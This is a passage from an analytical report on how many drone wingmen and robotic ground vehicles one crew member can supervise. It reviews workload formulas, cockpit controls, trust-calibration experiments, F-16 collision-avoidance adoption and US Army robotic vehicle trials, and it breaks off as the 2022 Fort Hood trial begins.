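The drop from 11 to 4 in the invented example is about 60 percent, and drops found in research can be as large. In a simulation of several uncrewed aircraft, Cummings and Mitchell found that including the time aircraft wait for the operator cut the predicted number one operator could manage by up to 67 percent, mostly because of lost situation awareness. They also tested a highly automated system, in which the operator steps in only for exceptions. This should remove most of the queuing, but the predicted number still fell by 36 percent because operators took time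 to grasp new situations.

According to the formula, a faster way to enter orders helps little if the pilot takes a minute to notice that an aircraft needs an order. If a new tablet halved IT from 30 seconds to 15, the number of aircraft one pilot could manage would rise from 11 to 21 with no waiting, but only from 4.3 to 5 with 60 seconds of waiting.

### What the formula leaves out

An operator whose average workload is manageable can still be overloaded when several machines need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates how busy one person would be supervising ten robot arms, based on measurements of a single arm. An arm handling test tubes needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of work, so ten would take up about 31 percent of the operator's time. But the paper warns that these averages don't show the most arms that could need help at once or the longest they could wait.

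In combat, several vehicles are likely to need help together because one event can affect them all. If an enemy starts jamming the radio or switches on a new missile radar, every CCA in the area may need new orders. Suppose four aircraft do, and the pilot takes 30 seconds to give each one its orders. The last one waits 90 seconds and, at 500 knots, flies about 23 kilometres in that time.

One remedy is to let the machines decide whether to ask for help. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) addresses how easily robots' requests for help can swamp an operator, who then becomes the bottleneck. In its model, a robot can either interrupt the operator or try to cope alone, at some risk of failure. Fewer interruptions would reduce a combat crew's workload, but the machines would make more choices without the crew and so have more chances to surprise it.

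The formula also treats the vehicles as separate jobs. Crandall and Cummings (2007) stated this assumption and also assumed that the operator is remote from the robots. Neither assumption fits a fighter pilot who is flying in formation with the CCAs and whose safety may depend on where they go. When one CCA unexpectedly leaves to chase a contact, the pilot may have to deal with that aircraft and also move two others to cover the gap.

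Sometimes, though, the lack of independence helps the pilot. Stassis reported that an agent flew several CCAs in formation in November 2026. If a pilot can give a group like that a single order, four aircraft may take little more attention than one until they split up. Pilots can't count on this in the hardest part of a fight, when the aircraft are most likely to be doing different things.

The formula counts 30 seconds spent on the wrong aircraft the same as 30 seconds spent on the right one. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues argued in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation* (2011) that an operator who doesn't get to a high-priority task in time can cause a catastrophe, and that software should help direct the operator's attention. An alert that ranks the aircraft by urgency might help more than one that only reports each problem as it occurs.

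People don't work at a constant rate either. *From One to Many* (2024) found that people rated a task as harder when more robots in a swarm were active, particularly in longer sessions, and that their emotional arousal rose. If the extra strain slows people down, IT grows with the number of vehicles, and the formula overestimates how many one person can manage in a large group. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapted fan-out into a model in which the operator's load changes over time, which seems a better fit for a mission that is quiet for an hour and frantic for three minutes.

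For aircraft, the formula's most important assumption is that the operator has nothing else to do. A pilot who can spare only a third of their time for CCAs could manage 3 or 4 instead of 11, even before allowing for waiting or surprises.

### The ratios on offer and the warnings about overload

People in and around the Air Force have suggested much larger teams than pilots have flown with. Trevithick gives a range of three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter. The low figure links to an article on Frank Kendall, and the high one to an article on Lockheed Martin's technology for the F-35. *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming* (Penney, 2022), a report from the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, cited industry studies that pointed to six or seven. The public flights in the table used at most two, and one simulator study used four. According to Trevithick, it is not entirely clear how many CCAs the Air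 Force now expects one person to run.

The formula shows how much independence these ratios require. With the invented figures of 30 seconds of attention and 60 of waiting, a pilot can manage three CCAs if each can go three minutes without help, or eight if each can go ten and a half minutes. Search describes a busy fighter pilot who has time for only one command every five minutes, far too few to manage either number. With three CCAs, each would get a command every 15 minutes, and with eight, every 40 minutes. Most air battles would require commands more often than that.

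A ratio of eight to one might describe what an air force buys, or what takes off together, rather than how many aircraft one pilot supervises. Penney distinguished CCAs tied to one flight leader from "untethered" ones that support the whole mission, and suggested that the untethered kind could increase numbers even further. Penney also quoted Tim Grayson, then an adviser to the Air Force secretary, on the idea that someone else might launch and operate a CCA at first, then hand it over to another aircraft later in the fight. This would spare the fighter pilot a long transit flight, but the new controller would have to learn quickly what the CCA is doing and what the previous controller told it.

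On 1 December 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on simulation and training that a "massive cognitive load" was overwhelming operators in general, Trevithick reported. On CCAs, Cropsey said "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". The worry here is more about the reports and sensor tracks coming back than about the time it takes to give orders. Cropsey's model for a solution was the phone, which is very complex inside but simple to use.

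This fits poorly with the Air Force Research Laboratory's claim that the Valkyrie flight reduced workload. Neither statement came with measurements. I think Cropsey's is more credible in one respect, because an acquisition official has little to gain from describing an unsolved problem in the programme, whereas a press release about a demonstration is written to report success.

Search says the number of drones one person can fly depends on the task. Someone landing the jet with a joystick can fly one, while someone managing patrols in fixed areas can handle "potentially hundreds". Both answers fit the formula, since NT is zero in the first case and might be hours in the second. They also fit the results in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). The paper recounts that Olsen and Wood, who studied fan-out in a simulated search task, saw the benefit of extra robots tail off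 at about eight. They suspected that the limit depended heavily on the task, and the crowdsourced experiments found some tasks with no such limit.

Search proposes writing this into the manuals. They would rate a task as harder for the agent if it needs commands more often than the operator can give them, so the same patrol could have one rating for an operator on the ground and another for a pilot in a fight. This is more useful than a fixed ratio of vehicles to operators, because a pilot who can easily manage six CCAs on patrol might be unable to manage the same six a minute after the first missile launch. The safe number to take is the number the pilot can manage at the worst moment, unless any extra aircraft can carry on safely without orders.

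The ground trials with two soldiers per robot had a ratio of half a robot per soldier, which is lower than the formula allows, because driving and operating the weapon were separate jobs.

### Tablets, voice and other controls

Most of the public tests have used tablets, and some of the strongest doubts about tablets come from the companies involved. Michael Atwood, a vice president at General Atomics, flew in a jet with one and recalled that "it was really hard to fly the airplane" while also thinking about a second aircraft, according to TWZ. John Clark, who then ran Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, said that touch-based control might be the fastest way to start experimenting but not "the end state". A tablet is easy to add to an old cockpit and to reprogram, which suits a test programme, but the pilot of a single-seat fighter has to look down and take a hand off the controls to use it.

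Neither opinion comes with a measurement of how long an order took or how much the pilot's own flying suffered in the meantime. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* cites experiments with other robots by Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman, in which the design of the interface strongly affected both how well people did a task and how many robots they could control at once. In *FleetScape*, even with a display built for supervising fleets, re-planning one route took most of a minute, which is a long time for a fighter pilot to look away from the sky.

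Voice control would leave the pilot's hands and eyes free. It would also feel familiar, since flight leaders already direct human wingmen with short, standard radio calls, and Penney argued that designers should model CCA teams on human formations. But the pilot may be straining against heavy g-forces or listening to two other people on the radio, and a misheard heading could send a CCA toward a friendly aircraft. An irregular patrol area is also harder to describe aloud than to draw on a map with a finger, which takes a couple of seconds.

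A joystick gives the most precise control but requires the most attention, so it makes sense mainly for landing or for rescuing an aircraft whose agent has failed. In a two-seat aircraft such as the F-15E, one person can fly while the other directs the CCAs, and Lockheed Martin has tested a touchscreen in the rear cockpit of an L-39 jet trainer. The F-22 and F-35, however, have only one seat.

The control device probably matters less than how much detail each order needs. Almost any device will do if the pilot can say or tap "patrol north" and let the agent fill in the rest. But a pilot who doesn't trust the agent with the details, and enters six waypoints instead, will be slow even with a very good tablet.

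## How crews' trust follows the machine's reliability

Doubts about an agent limit how many aircraft a pilot can manage, so it matters whether pilots' trust rises and falls with how well the agent works.

In experiments across many fields, people's trust follows the machine's reliability, though unevenly. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, a study of software that recognises pills, lists three patterns from earlier research: trust at any moment depends strongly on trust the moment before, failures lower trust more than successes raise it, and trust tends to settle after repeated use of the same system.

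Because a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it, a small difference in reliability can determine whether trust rises or falls. Suppose a pilot's trust in a CCA starts at 70 on a scale of 0 to 100, and each success adds 2 points while each failure takes away 10. After ten tasks, trust falls to 66 if the CCA gets eight right, but rises to 78 if it gets nine right. Real people's trust levels off before it reaches 0 or 100, but one pilot might still end up checking everything while another, with a slightly more reliable aircraft, hardly checks at all.

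### Good and bad advice from four CCAs

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 training simulator. Each flew four missions of up to 15 minutes against enemy air defences, using a tablet in the cockpit to command four CCAs. On every mission they had to tell real targets from decoys among five contacts and attack only the real ones.

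The CCAs combined their sensor readings into a confidence score for each contact. Participants had orders to treat a score above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack. An experimenter controlled whether the scores were right. Participants who doubted a score could open the readings from the individual CCAs and compare them with it. After each decision, a message told the participant whether the contact had been a target or a decoy, so participants soon found out when the advice was bad. On two of the missions, some fishing boats also turned hostile, and participants had to steer around them.

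A small scale on the tablet let people rate their trust from 1 to 5 at any time, and it blinked after 45 seconds to remind them. Scielzo and Lin gave more weight to ratings that came soon after a message about a decision. Mean trust was 3.82 in the good missions and 2.37 in the bad ones, a large gap on a five-point scale. The ratings clustered around 2 and 3.8, as if most people had formed one of two opinions of the system.

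One of the two good missions had correct advice throughout, while the other had correct advice for the first three contacts and wrong advice for the last two. One bad mission had wrong advice throughout, and the other improved after three contacts. (Scielzo and Lin's design table labels two of the missions differently, but only the labels in their text fit the results.) Trust didn't differ significantly between the two good missions or between the two bad ones, and Scielzo and Lin concluded that early accuracy set the level of trust for the whole mission.

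That conclusion is a little too strong, because it rests on averages for whole missions. An average includes the ratings from before the advice changed, so it would stay fairly high even if trust collapsed near the end, though probably not high enough to explain the result. The pooled figures imply that if trust had tracked the quality of the advice instantly, it would have averaged about one point lower in the mission where the advice went bad than in the one where it stayed good. A study of this size should have detected that gap. So trust probably lagged behind the change in advice, by minutes at least. If a CCA's sensors start to fail halfway through a sortie, the crew could keep trusting it because it worked well in the first half.

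Trust during one mission seemed to have no meaningful effect on trust during the next. Scielzo and Lin suggested that this was because the system's accuracy was unpredictable overall. If so, pilots who fly for months with a CCA that is consistently good or bad may carry their opinion of it from one flight to the next.

Trust was less useful for predicting how well people did. Participants identified more contacts correctly and followed more recommendations in the good missions, as expected, since following good advice gives the right answer. The continuous trust score did not significantly predict either result, although the correlations were positive. Scores on a longer questionnaire after each mission did correlate with accuracy (0.41) and with following recommendations (0.48). But people had already read the messages about their decisions by then, so doing well may have raised their trust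 rather than the reverse. In their discussion, Scielzo and Lin describe both measures as related to performance, which goes beyond their results for the continuous score.

An earlier experiment gave that score better support. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, had 28 people direct four or eight drones to find survivors of an imaginary tornado and bring them supplies. The software suggested routes, and every three minutes the suggestions switched between good and poor without notice. When people reported high trust, they also showed more of the behaviour that indicates trust. A simple score can therefore reflect how people treat advice, even if it doesn't predict how well the mission goes.

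The F-16 results warrant caution. Scielzo and Lin work for CAE, the simulator maker that funded the study, and they recommend wider use of a trust score that CAE researchers helped develop. The pilots averaged 50 years old, older than most pilots in a fighter squadron, while the novices averaged about 33. The pilots began more willing to trust technology in general (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5), but because of the age gap, this difference can't be attributed to their flying experience.

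The experiment also varied the CCAs' advice, not their movements. The aircraft carried out orders using behaviours the researchers had prepared, so nobody had to decide whether an odd turn was a mistake. Participants clearly learned whether each piece of advice was right, whereas a pilot who sees a CCA turn unexpectedly may never find out whether the turn was right.

### One faulty aircraft among four

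A pilot with several CCAs needs a separate opinion of each. In Keller and Rice's (2009) *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, 36 participants did a tracking task, which stood in for flying a drone, while watching two gauges. Each gauge had its own automated aid, one more reliable than the other. Participants seemed to merge their experience of both aids into one opinion of the whole system. For example, if one aid is right 95 times in 100 and the other 70 times, a person who treats both as right about 82 times will undertrust the better aid and overtrust the worse one.

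Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, wondered whether this would hold for real operators doing a realistic job. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes the resulting experiment. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some retired, each flew six scenarios with four CCAs in an immersive cockpit simulator. In four scenarios, one aircraft made an error. According to *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* (Mator and Piper), it lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report this within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one CCA to strike an important ground target, so the researchers had both a choice and a rating to study.

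The faulty aircraft did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three, but it demanded more mental effort than the others. Pilots reported less workload with aircraft they trusted more. In some scenarios the researchers split the CCAs into two types, called Snake and Lion, in case this helped pilots tell them apart, but it made no detectable difference. Lyons told Dolan that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care which type an aircraft was.

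The experiment had only 13 pilots, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and Lyons stressed that others need to repeat it. The fault was also mild, brief and easy to trace to one aircraft, because the battle manager identified the faulty aircraft if the pilot missed it. In combat, a pilot may know only that one of four CCAs is sending a false track, which would make it harder to keep trusting the three that are working properly.

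*Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026) reports a newer experiment with a contrary result. People monitored two drones while also managing an automated collision warning aid. When one drone was unreliable, they trusted and used the perfectly reliable one less. Expertise might explain why fighter pilots were better at judging each aircraft separately, but the two experiments also differed in their tasks, errors and number of machines, so they can't show whether expertise was the cause.

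One aircraft's fault is sometimes a good reason to trust the others less. If a CCA turns toward empty sky because its sensor has broken, the pilot should go on trusting the other three, but if the cause is a bug in a software update that all four received, doing so would be overtrust. Pilots in the Air Force experiment did not have to make this distinction, but pilots who fly with real CCAs will, since aircraft in the same formation may share an agent.

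The kind of error a machine makes also affects how people use it. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people monitor drones with a collision warning aid that tended either to miss real dangers or to give false alarms. People often notice false alarms more than misses, so the researchers made the two equally noticeable. Trust then fell by a similar amount in both cases, but people acted on warnings more often when the aid was prone to misses, and were more willing to rely on its silence when it was prone to false alarms.

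It is fairly sensible for crews to respond differently to false alarms and missed dangers. An aid that warns too freely is unlikely to stay silent in real danger, and one that often misses dangers may still be right when it does warn. A single trust rating hides this difference. Two pilots might both rate a CCA at 2 out of 5, one because it keeps reporting missile launches that never happened and the other because it missed a real one. The first may start ignoring its warnings, while the second keeps watching the sky even when it reports nothing.

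### What F-16 pilots learned from a system that rarely acts

Most of these experiments lasted no more than a couple of hours. The longest record of fighter pilots' trust in a machine that can take control concerns the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, perhaps because the pilot has passed out under heavy g-forces, the system takes over, levels the wings, pulls up at 5 g and hands back control. Pilots can switch the system off, so it can protect only those who trust it enough to leave it on.

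*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the system's developers tried to win pilots' trust. They ranked avoiding a collision third among their aims, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. They had pilots fly toward terrain and pull up by hand at the limit of their comfort, to find out when an automatic pull-up would feel premature. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The developers used the term "nuisance budget" for the time between this comfort limit and the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. If that time were 1.5 seconds (an invented figure), the system would have 1.5 seconds in which to act without annoying the pilot.

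In interviews, 15 test pilots said they trusted the system mainly because it gave no false alarms. They also valued its reliability, which was nearly 98 percent, and that it pulled up much as they had been trained to do. Two arrows on the head-up display moved toward each other as a possible collision approached, so pilots could anticipate when the system would take over. Most of these features make the system less likely to surprise its pilot. But Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots who believed it would always save them might fly more aggressively, using the arrows to judge how close to the ground they could go.

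Researchers then studied the system in ordinary squadrons from 2015 to 2018, through surveys and interviews with about 500 F-16 pilots. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises the results year by year.

| Year of study | Survey responses | Interviews | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| Second | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
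| Third | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced the system taking over. The system made many errors in the first year, pilots knew little about it, and some units flew with it off. Even so, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, judged that most pilots trusted it appropriately. They kept a healthy scepticism, gained confidence when it saved someone, and tended to blame its faults on hardware. Blaming hardware limits the damage to trust, because a mechanic can replace a bad part without anyone doubting the idea behind the system. But blaming hardware leads to overtrust if the software is at fault.

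The tipping point came in the second year, when the system saved a student pilot and a video of the event spread through the squadrons. By the third year the video had become, in Lyons's words, "kind of legendary". If the activation rate does mean the share of pilots with direct experience, about two thirds of pilots had still never felt the system act in an emergency. Their trust came largely from the video and other people's stories. They could also get to know the manoeuvre by triggering a recovery themselves in training.

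These results fit the idea that trust follows reliability, but they don't show how much of the change in trust came from pilots' learning and how much from improvements to the machine. Engineers used the pilots' answers to improve the system during the study, and by the third year they had a fix on the way for a new kind of unwanted activation. The number of respondents also fell each year. Even when every pilot trusts the system, that trust may not match its reliability. Ho and colleagues reported that the arrows could change how pilots flew on operations, as the researchers who studied the test pilots had feared.

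A CCA will be much harder to judge than the collision system, which has one job and one manoeuvre and is nearly always right to do nothing. Many F-16 pilots flew for years without it activating once. When it does act, the pilot can usually tell afterwards whether the ground was dangerously close. A CCA acts throughout the flight, in many different ways, and a good move may look odd for reasons the pilot can't see. If it makes 200 visible choices in a sortie and the pilot expects 99 percent of them, it will still surprise the pilot twice.

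Constant action does give the pilot more to learn from. Fifty sorties at that rate contain 10,000 choices, enough for a pilot to notice that the CCA handles patrols well but makes poor turns near the edge of its area. Most pilots see the collision system activate a handful of times at best, so they can't check its reliability for themselves. But software updates may make some of the CCA's past choices a poor guide to its next one, whereas the collision system's basic action stayed the same for all three years. Training can supply some of the missing experience, but it has to change with the software.

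### Reading trust from eyes, heads and takeovers

Pilots can't fill in questionnaires during a dogfight, so researchers have looked for signs of trust they can record in flight. In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) tested nine pilots in real aircraft. An agent controlled the pilot's aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot monitored it and worked on a separate mission task. The team recorded where the pilots looked, their workload and their performance on the task across nine combat situations.

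They proposed three signs of trust and compared them with ordinary trust questionnaires. The first was whether the pilot disengaged the agent. The second was the cross-check ratio, the share of time the pilot spends checking on the agent. For example, a pilot who spends 6 of every 20 seconds checking would have a ratio of 30 percent. The third was workload, since supervising an agent closely takes effort. A pilot who trusts the agent should leave it engaged, check it less and have more attention for the mission.

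The pilots rode in the aircraft they were judging, which makes these flights more realistic than a simulator. A CCA pilot, however, watches a separate aircraft, often through a display or at a distance, and can't feel its turns. For that pilot, a low cross-check ratio might mean only that there is little to see.

Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the trust was justified. Highland and colleagues left it to future work to sort their measurements into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, presented a rule for doing so that adds the pilot's own ability:

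overtrust: believed reliability > pilot's success rate > agent's true reliability

undertrust: believed reliability < pilot's success rate < agent's true reliability

Suppose a pilot would win 70 of 100 similar dogfights by hand and the agent would win 60, but the pilot believes it would win 80. The pilot overtrusts the agent, and leaving it in control means ten fewer wins. If the agent would actually win 90, the pilot is still wrong about its reliability but right to let it fly, so by Taylor's rule there is nothing to correct. The rule is narrower than asking whether trust matches reliability, but it focuses on the errors that lead to the wrong choice of who flies.

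Someone has to supply those numbers during the fight. Taylor's team tried showing pilots an estimate of the agent's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and found it "challenging to compute". Developers can measure an agent's average success in tests, but the average is least useful in situations the tests never covered. So a researcher who tracks a pilot's gaze may still not know whether the pilot is looking in the right place.

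Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, used some of the same measures to test a remedy, an aid that helps pilots divide attention between watching the agent and doing other work. Pilots took part in live aerial combat manoeuvres, with and without the aid, while doing non-flying tasks related to the fight. The researchers tracked gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the aid, task performance and trust rose and workload fell.

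This is promising, because watching the agent more closely would normally leave less time for the tasks. But the researchers only simulated the agents' control of the aircraft, so pilots might react differently to a learned agent that actually flies it. Higher trust is also an improvement only if trust was too low before. An aid could make pilots more comfortable with an agent they should trust less, and their task scores might rise until it made a serious mistake.

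Gaze is hard to interpret as a sign of trust. A pilot may stop checking the agent because it has flown well for ten minutes, or because the mission task has become overwhelming and leaves no time for anything else, and an eye tracker records the same thing in both cases. Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, studied how workload changes with factors such as the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions. A pilot's gaze can therefore shift because the enemy has moved closer, with no change in trust. Frequent checking is also ambiguous, since it may come from doubt, a confusing display or good habits.

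Head position helps show whether a pilot is looking into the cockpit or over a shoulder, but not whether a pilot looking over a shoulder is following the enemy or checking where the agent's turn is taking the aircraft.

A takeover shows plainly that the pilot has stopped relying on the agent, but not necessarily that the pilot distrusts it. Pilots also take over to follow a test rule or to try something themselves, and a pilot who never takes over may not have noticed the problem. For example, the X-62A safety pilots never disengaged the agents in the 2023 dogfights, but it is hard to tell from this how much they trusted the agents. The amount of trust a pilot requires can also change. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) discusses how both trust and the thresholds for it vary in flight. A pilot whose opinion of the agent hasn't changed might accept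 a slightly odd turn at 20,000 feet but override the same turn close to the ground.

Heart rate is even weaker evidence. Scielzo and Lin gave their participants wrist sensors, but the simulator's metal shell interfered with the signal, and they got usable heart data only from the pilots. They compared the 30 seconds before and after each message about a decision with the rest of the mission. The difference was statistically significant but less than a tenth of the normal variation. In a real dogfight, hard turns and fear would probably mask it. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) left bodily measures out of its analysis of trust because they are better measures of stress than of trust.

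Combining several bodily and behavioural signs might help to estimate trust. Gibbs (2024) built a preliminary model that does this, using data from 22 people supervising drones. The model was trained on the participants' own trust ratings and on experts' observations of them. It might save pilots from having to rate their trust in flight, but if the ratings and observations were misleading, the model will repeat their errors.

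Ranes and colleagues give good reason to doubt that trust ratings predict how crews use automation. They had 17 US Army aviators do four tasks at once on a computer, with automation available for each task. Trials lasted about five minutes, and the automation was 70 percent reliable in some and 90 percent in others. Neither the aviators' general attitude to technology nor their trust in this automation predicted how long they left it on. The difference in reliability had no significant effect either, perhaps because five minutes was too short for them to notice it. When a prompt suggested switching the automation on, they were more likely to agree if their workload was high.

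At least some aviators hand work to a machine because they are busy, whatever they think of the machine. The study shows that overload is a realistic explanation when a pilot stops supervising, but with 17 people and nothing at stake, it doesn't prove that trust is irrelevant in combat. Hartzler and colleagues explained that trust ratings and behaviour can differ because questionnaires mostly capture beliefs about the machine, whereas behaviour also depends on the risks of the moment, and because researchers usually give the questionnaire after the behaviour is over. Soldiers' trust ratings of robotic vehicles may differ from their behaviour for the same reasons.

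Researchers can probably best tell trust from overload by looking at the pilot's other work. A pilot who stops checking the agent but does the mission task well probably trusts it, while one who is also doing the mission task badly is probably overloaded. Researchers can also vary the agent's reliability, as Scielzo and Lin did with the advice, and see whether the pilot's checking changes with it. This is easy in a simulator, but few test teams would deliberately make an agent fly badly in a live dogfight.

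Telling overtrust from overload will matter more if cockpits start responding to pilots' trust automatically. Scielzo and Lin want displays that detect a pilot's trust and change what they show to correct it. If a pilot was too overloaded to check the agent, such a display might mistake this for overtrust and put up a warning about the agent, which would add to the pilot's workload.

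## What happened when armoured crews operated robotic vehicles

The US Army has been asking soldiers about their trust in ground robots since October 2018, when eight soldiers and Marines became the first troops to operate its Wingman robot. Soldiers in the Army's trials mostly teleoperated the robots, so the results are more informative about remote driving and unreliable equipment than about surprising choices by an agent.

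### Wingman at Fort Benning, 2018

Wingman paired a crewed Humvee, a light wheeled vehicle, with a second Humvee that was an armed robot. The crew of five consisted of a driver, a commander, someone to run a long-range scouting sensor, and an operator and a gunner for the robot. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2019), in *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)*, describe a week of gunnery in Georgia with one crew of soldiers and one of Marines. An engineer drove the crewed Humvee for both crews.

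The robot's operator could steer with a gamepad or plot waypoints on a touchscreen. Waypoints were awkward to use because they appeared slightly out of place on the map and were hard to edit in a moving Humvee. The gunner could only teleoperate the gun. In earlier simulator sessions, both crews had used software that turned the gun toward targets found by the scouting sensor. They liked this automation and asked for it on the real robot, but it was not yet accurate enough there.

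Each run had seven engagements, each worth up to 100 points, and a crew needed at least 70 points to qualify on an engagement. In a dry run, the crew carried out the engagements without ammunition.

| Run | Soldiers' score out of 700 | Marines' score out of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| First dry run, 22 October | 519 | 477 |
| First live run, 23 October | 306 | 178 |
| Last dry run, 25 October | 677 | 579 |
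| Last live run, 25 October | 563 | 327 |

Both crews improved within days, but both did much worse with live ammunition. The equipment explains much of the difference. On the first live runs, each crew failed to fire at all in three of the seven engagements. The engineering team scored only 556 in its own live demonstration, slightly less than the soldiers scored two days later. Driving can't explain the difference, because a safety rule kept the robot's wheels blocked whenever its gun was loaded.

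The camera picture also jumped when gunners armed the gun. They had learned to disarm it after every engagement, which the developers hadn't expected. If a gunner then squeezed the grip, the mount went into a "surveillance mode" that raised the gun but left the camera where it was. Rearming the gun then moved both the gun and the camera. The mount was designed to do this, but it disoriented the gunners, and the engineers later turned the mode off.

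Several crew members said that losing the radio link to the robot had damaged their trust in it. When the link failed, they saw an error message but no instructions for what to do next. Some felt unsafe around the gun, and their concern was justified. On the last day it once fired at too high an angle, and once it kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch. Nobody complained of too much information, and the robot's operator often had too little to do.

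### Fort Carson, 2020

In the Army's next big trial, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, controlled four robots from two modified Bradley armoured vehicles for a month in the summer of 2020, according to Roque's *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment*. The robots were M113s, old tracked personnel carriers converted to stand in for the planned robotic combat vehicles (RCVs). Each Bradley carried six soldiers, or three per robot, compared with five people for one robot in Wingman.

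Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman, who ran the Army's combat vehicle modernisation, called the experiment "100 percent successful" because its purpose was to learn. He praised the map that showed crews where the robots were, and told Defense News (2020) and other outlets that operators had needed only about 30 minutes to learn the system. The target recognition software worked when the robot stood still, but the Army had not yet worked out how to use it on the move.

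The sergeants who used the robots were more guarded. In *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* (Lacdan, 2020), Sgt. Matthew Morris said operators couldn't see far enough down steep slopes, where a robot might overturn. Sgt. Scott Conklin thought a two-person crew could handle the extra work but found the pace of operating with all-round cameras frenetic. Afterwards, according to Defense Daily, Maj. Cory Wallace, a lead official for the RCV, said the Army didn't know how long soldiers could keep going "before they just get burned out staring at a screen".

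Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) describe the same trial in much more detail in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*. Twelve soldiers took part, four trained to operate the Bradleys and eight to operate the robots. Four robot crews completed the live gunnery, which was scored out of 700 points, as in 2018.

| Robot crew | Engagements passed | Total score listed |
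|---|---|---|
| Crew 7 | 3 of 7 | 299 |
| Crew 4 | 6 of 7 | 600 |
| Crew 3 | 7 of 7 | 684 |
| Crew 6 | 7 of 7 | 685 |

Crew 3 probably came first, because its seven scores add up to 689 and that total fits the average Brewer and colleagues give for the four crews. Crew 7 had the least experience. It was slow to identify targets and then to hit them.

The soldiers also filled in questionnaires. In one, they rated the "situational awareness" systems, such as the cameras that gave an all-round view, from 0 to 100. In another, they rated how far they agreed with statements about the robot from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral.

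| Average rating | Robot operators | Robot gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the awareness systems (0–100) | 25.9 | 50.6 |
| Robot is intelligent (1–7) | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Robot is safe (1–7) | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Robot is trustworthy (1–7) | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Robot's autonomous capability (1–7) | 1.43 | 2.00 |

The operators, who drove the robots, gave lower ratings than the gunners did on every measure. They depended on the cameras to drive, so display failures may have affected them most, and their low trust could therefore be accurate. Brewer and colleagues describe that trust as less than optimal, but they give no failure rates for the cameras or the driving software, so it is impossible to tell whether the operators trusted the equipment too little or were right to distrust it.

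Two crews passed every engagement despite low trust. One reason may be that the soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the automation, even after substantial training. The half hour Coffman mentioned may be enough to learn what the controls do, but learning when to let the machine drive takes longer. The robot could also travel only at limited speed in autonomous mode, partly for safety, so an operator in a hurry might have steered by hand however much they trusted the software.

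The gunners' rating of 2.00 for autonomy is odder, because they hadn't used the self-driving mode. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators' opinions may have influenced them, which is plausible, since F-16 pilots' confidence in their collision avoidance system also spread largely through other people's stories. But the gunners were also watching through cameras on the same robot and could have seen for themselves when it drove badly, so both groups may have been reacting to the same faults.

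The soldiers' answers to a questionnaire about the gunnery, on a scale from 1 to 5, are similarly puzzling. The Bradley crews gave lower average ratings (2.15 and 2.66) than the robot crews (2.97 and 3.34), although they had little to do with the robots during the shooting. They may have picked up other people's doubts or disliked having such a small part.

None of these differences is strong evidence. The averages for the robot are consistent with seven answers from operators and six from gunners, but only eight soldiers were trained to run the robots, so some probably answered twice. Changing one operator's answer from the bottom mark to the top would raise the operators' average by almost a point. The robots were also early prototypes built on decades-old vehicles.

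Brewer and colleagues also analysed transcripts of four gunnery runs. In most of them, words such as "look" and "saw" made up about 6 to 8 percent of what the crew said, compared with about 4 percent in the lowest-scoring run. They suggest that using such words more often might be a sign of a team working well. But a crew that finds more targets also has more sightings to report, which may explain the higher percentages.

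### Fort Hood, 2022

Two years later the Army tripled the size of the experiment. At Fort Hood, Texas, soldiers of the 1st Squadron, 7th Cavalry Regiment ran 12 robots from six control vehicles across four platoons, according to *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* (Aliotta, 2022). The robots now included purpose-built light and medium prototypes. The soldiers scouted and guarded ground against troops from another regiment who played the enemy, which tests a crew's attention more than targets on a range do.

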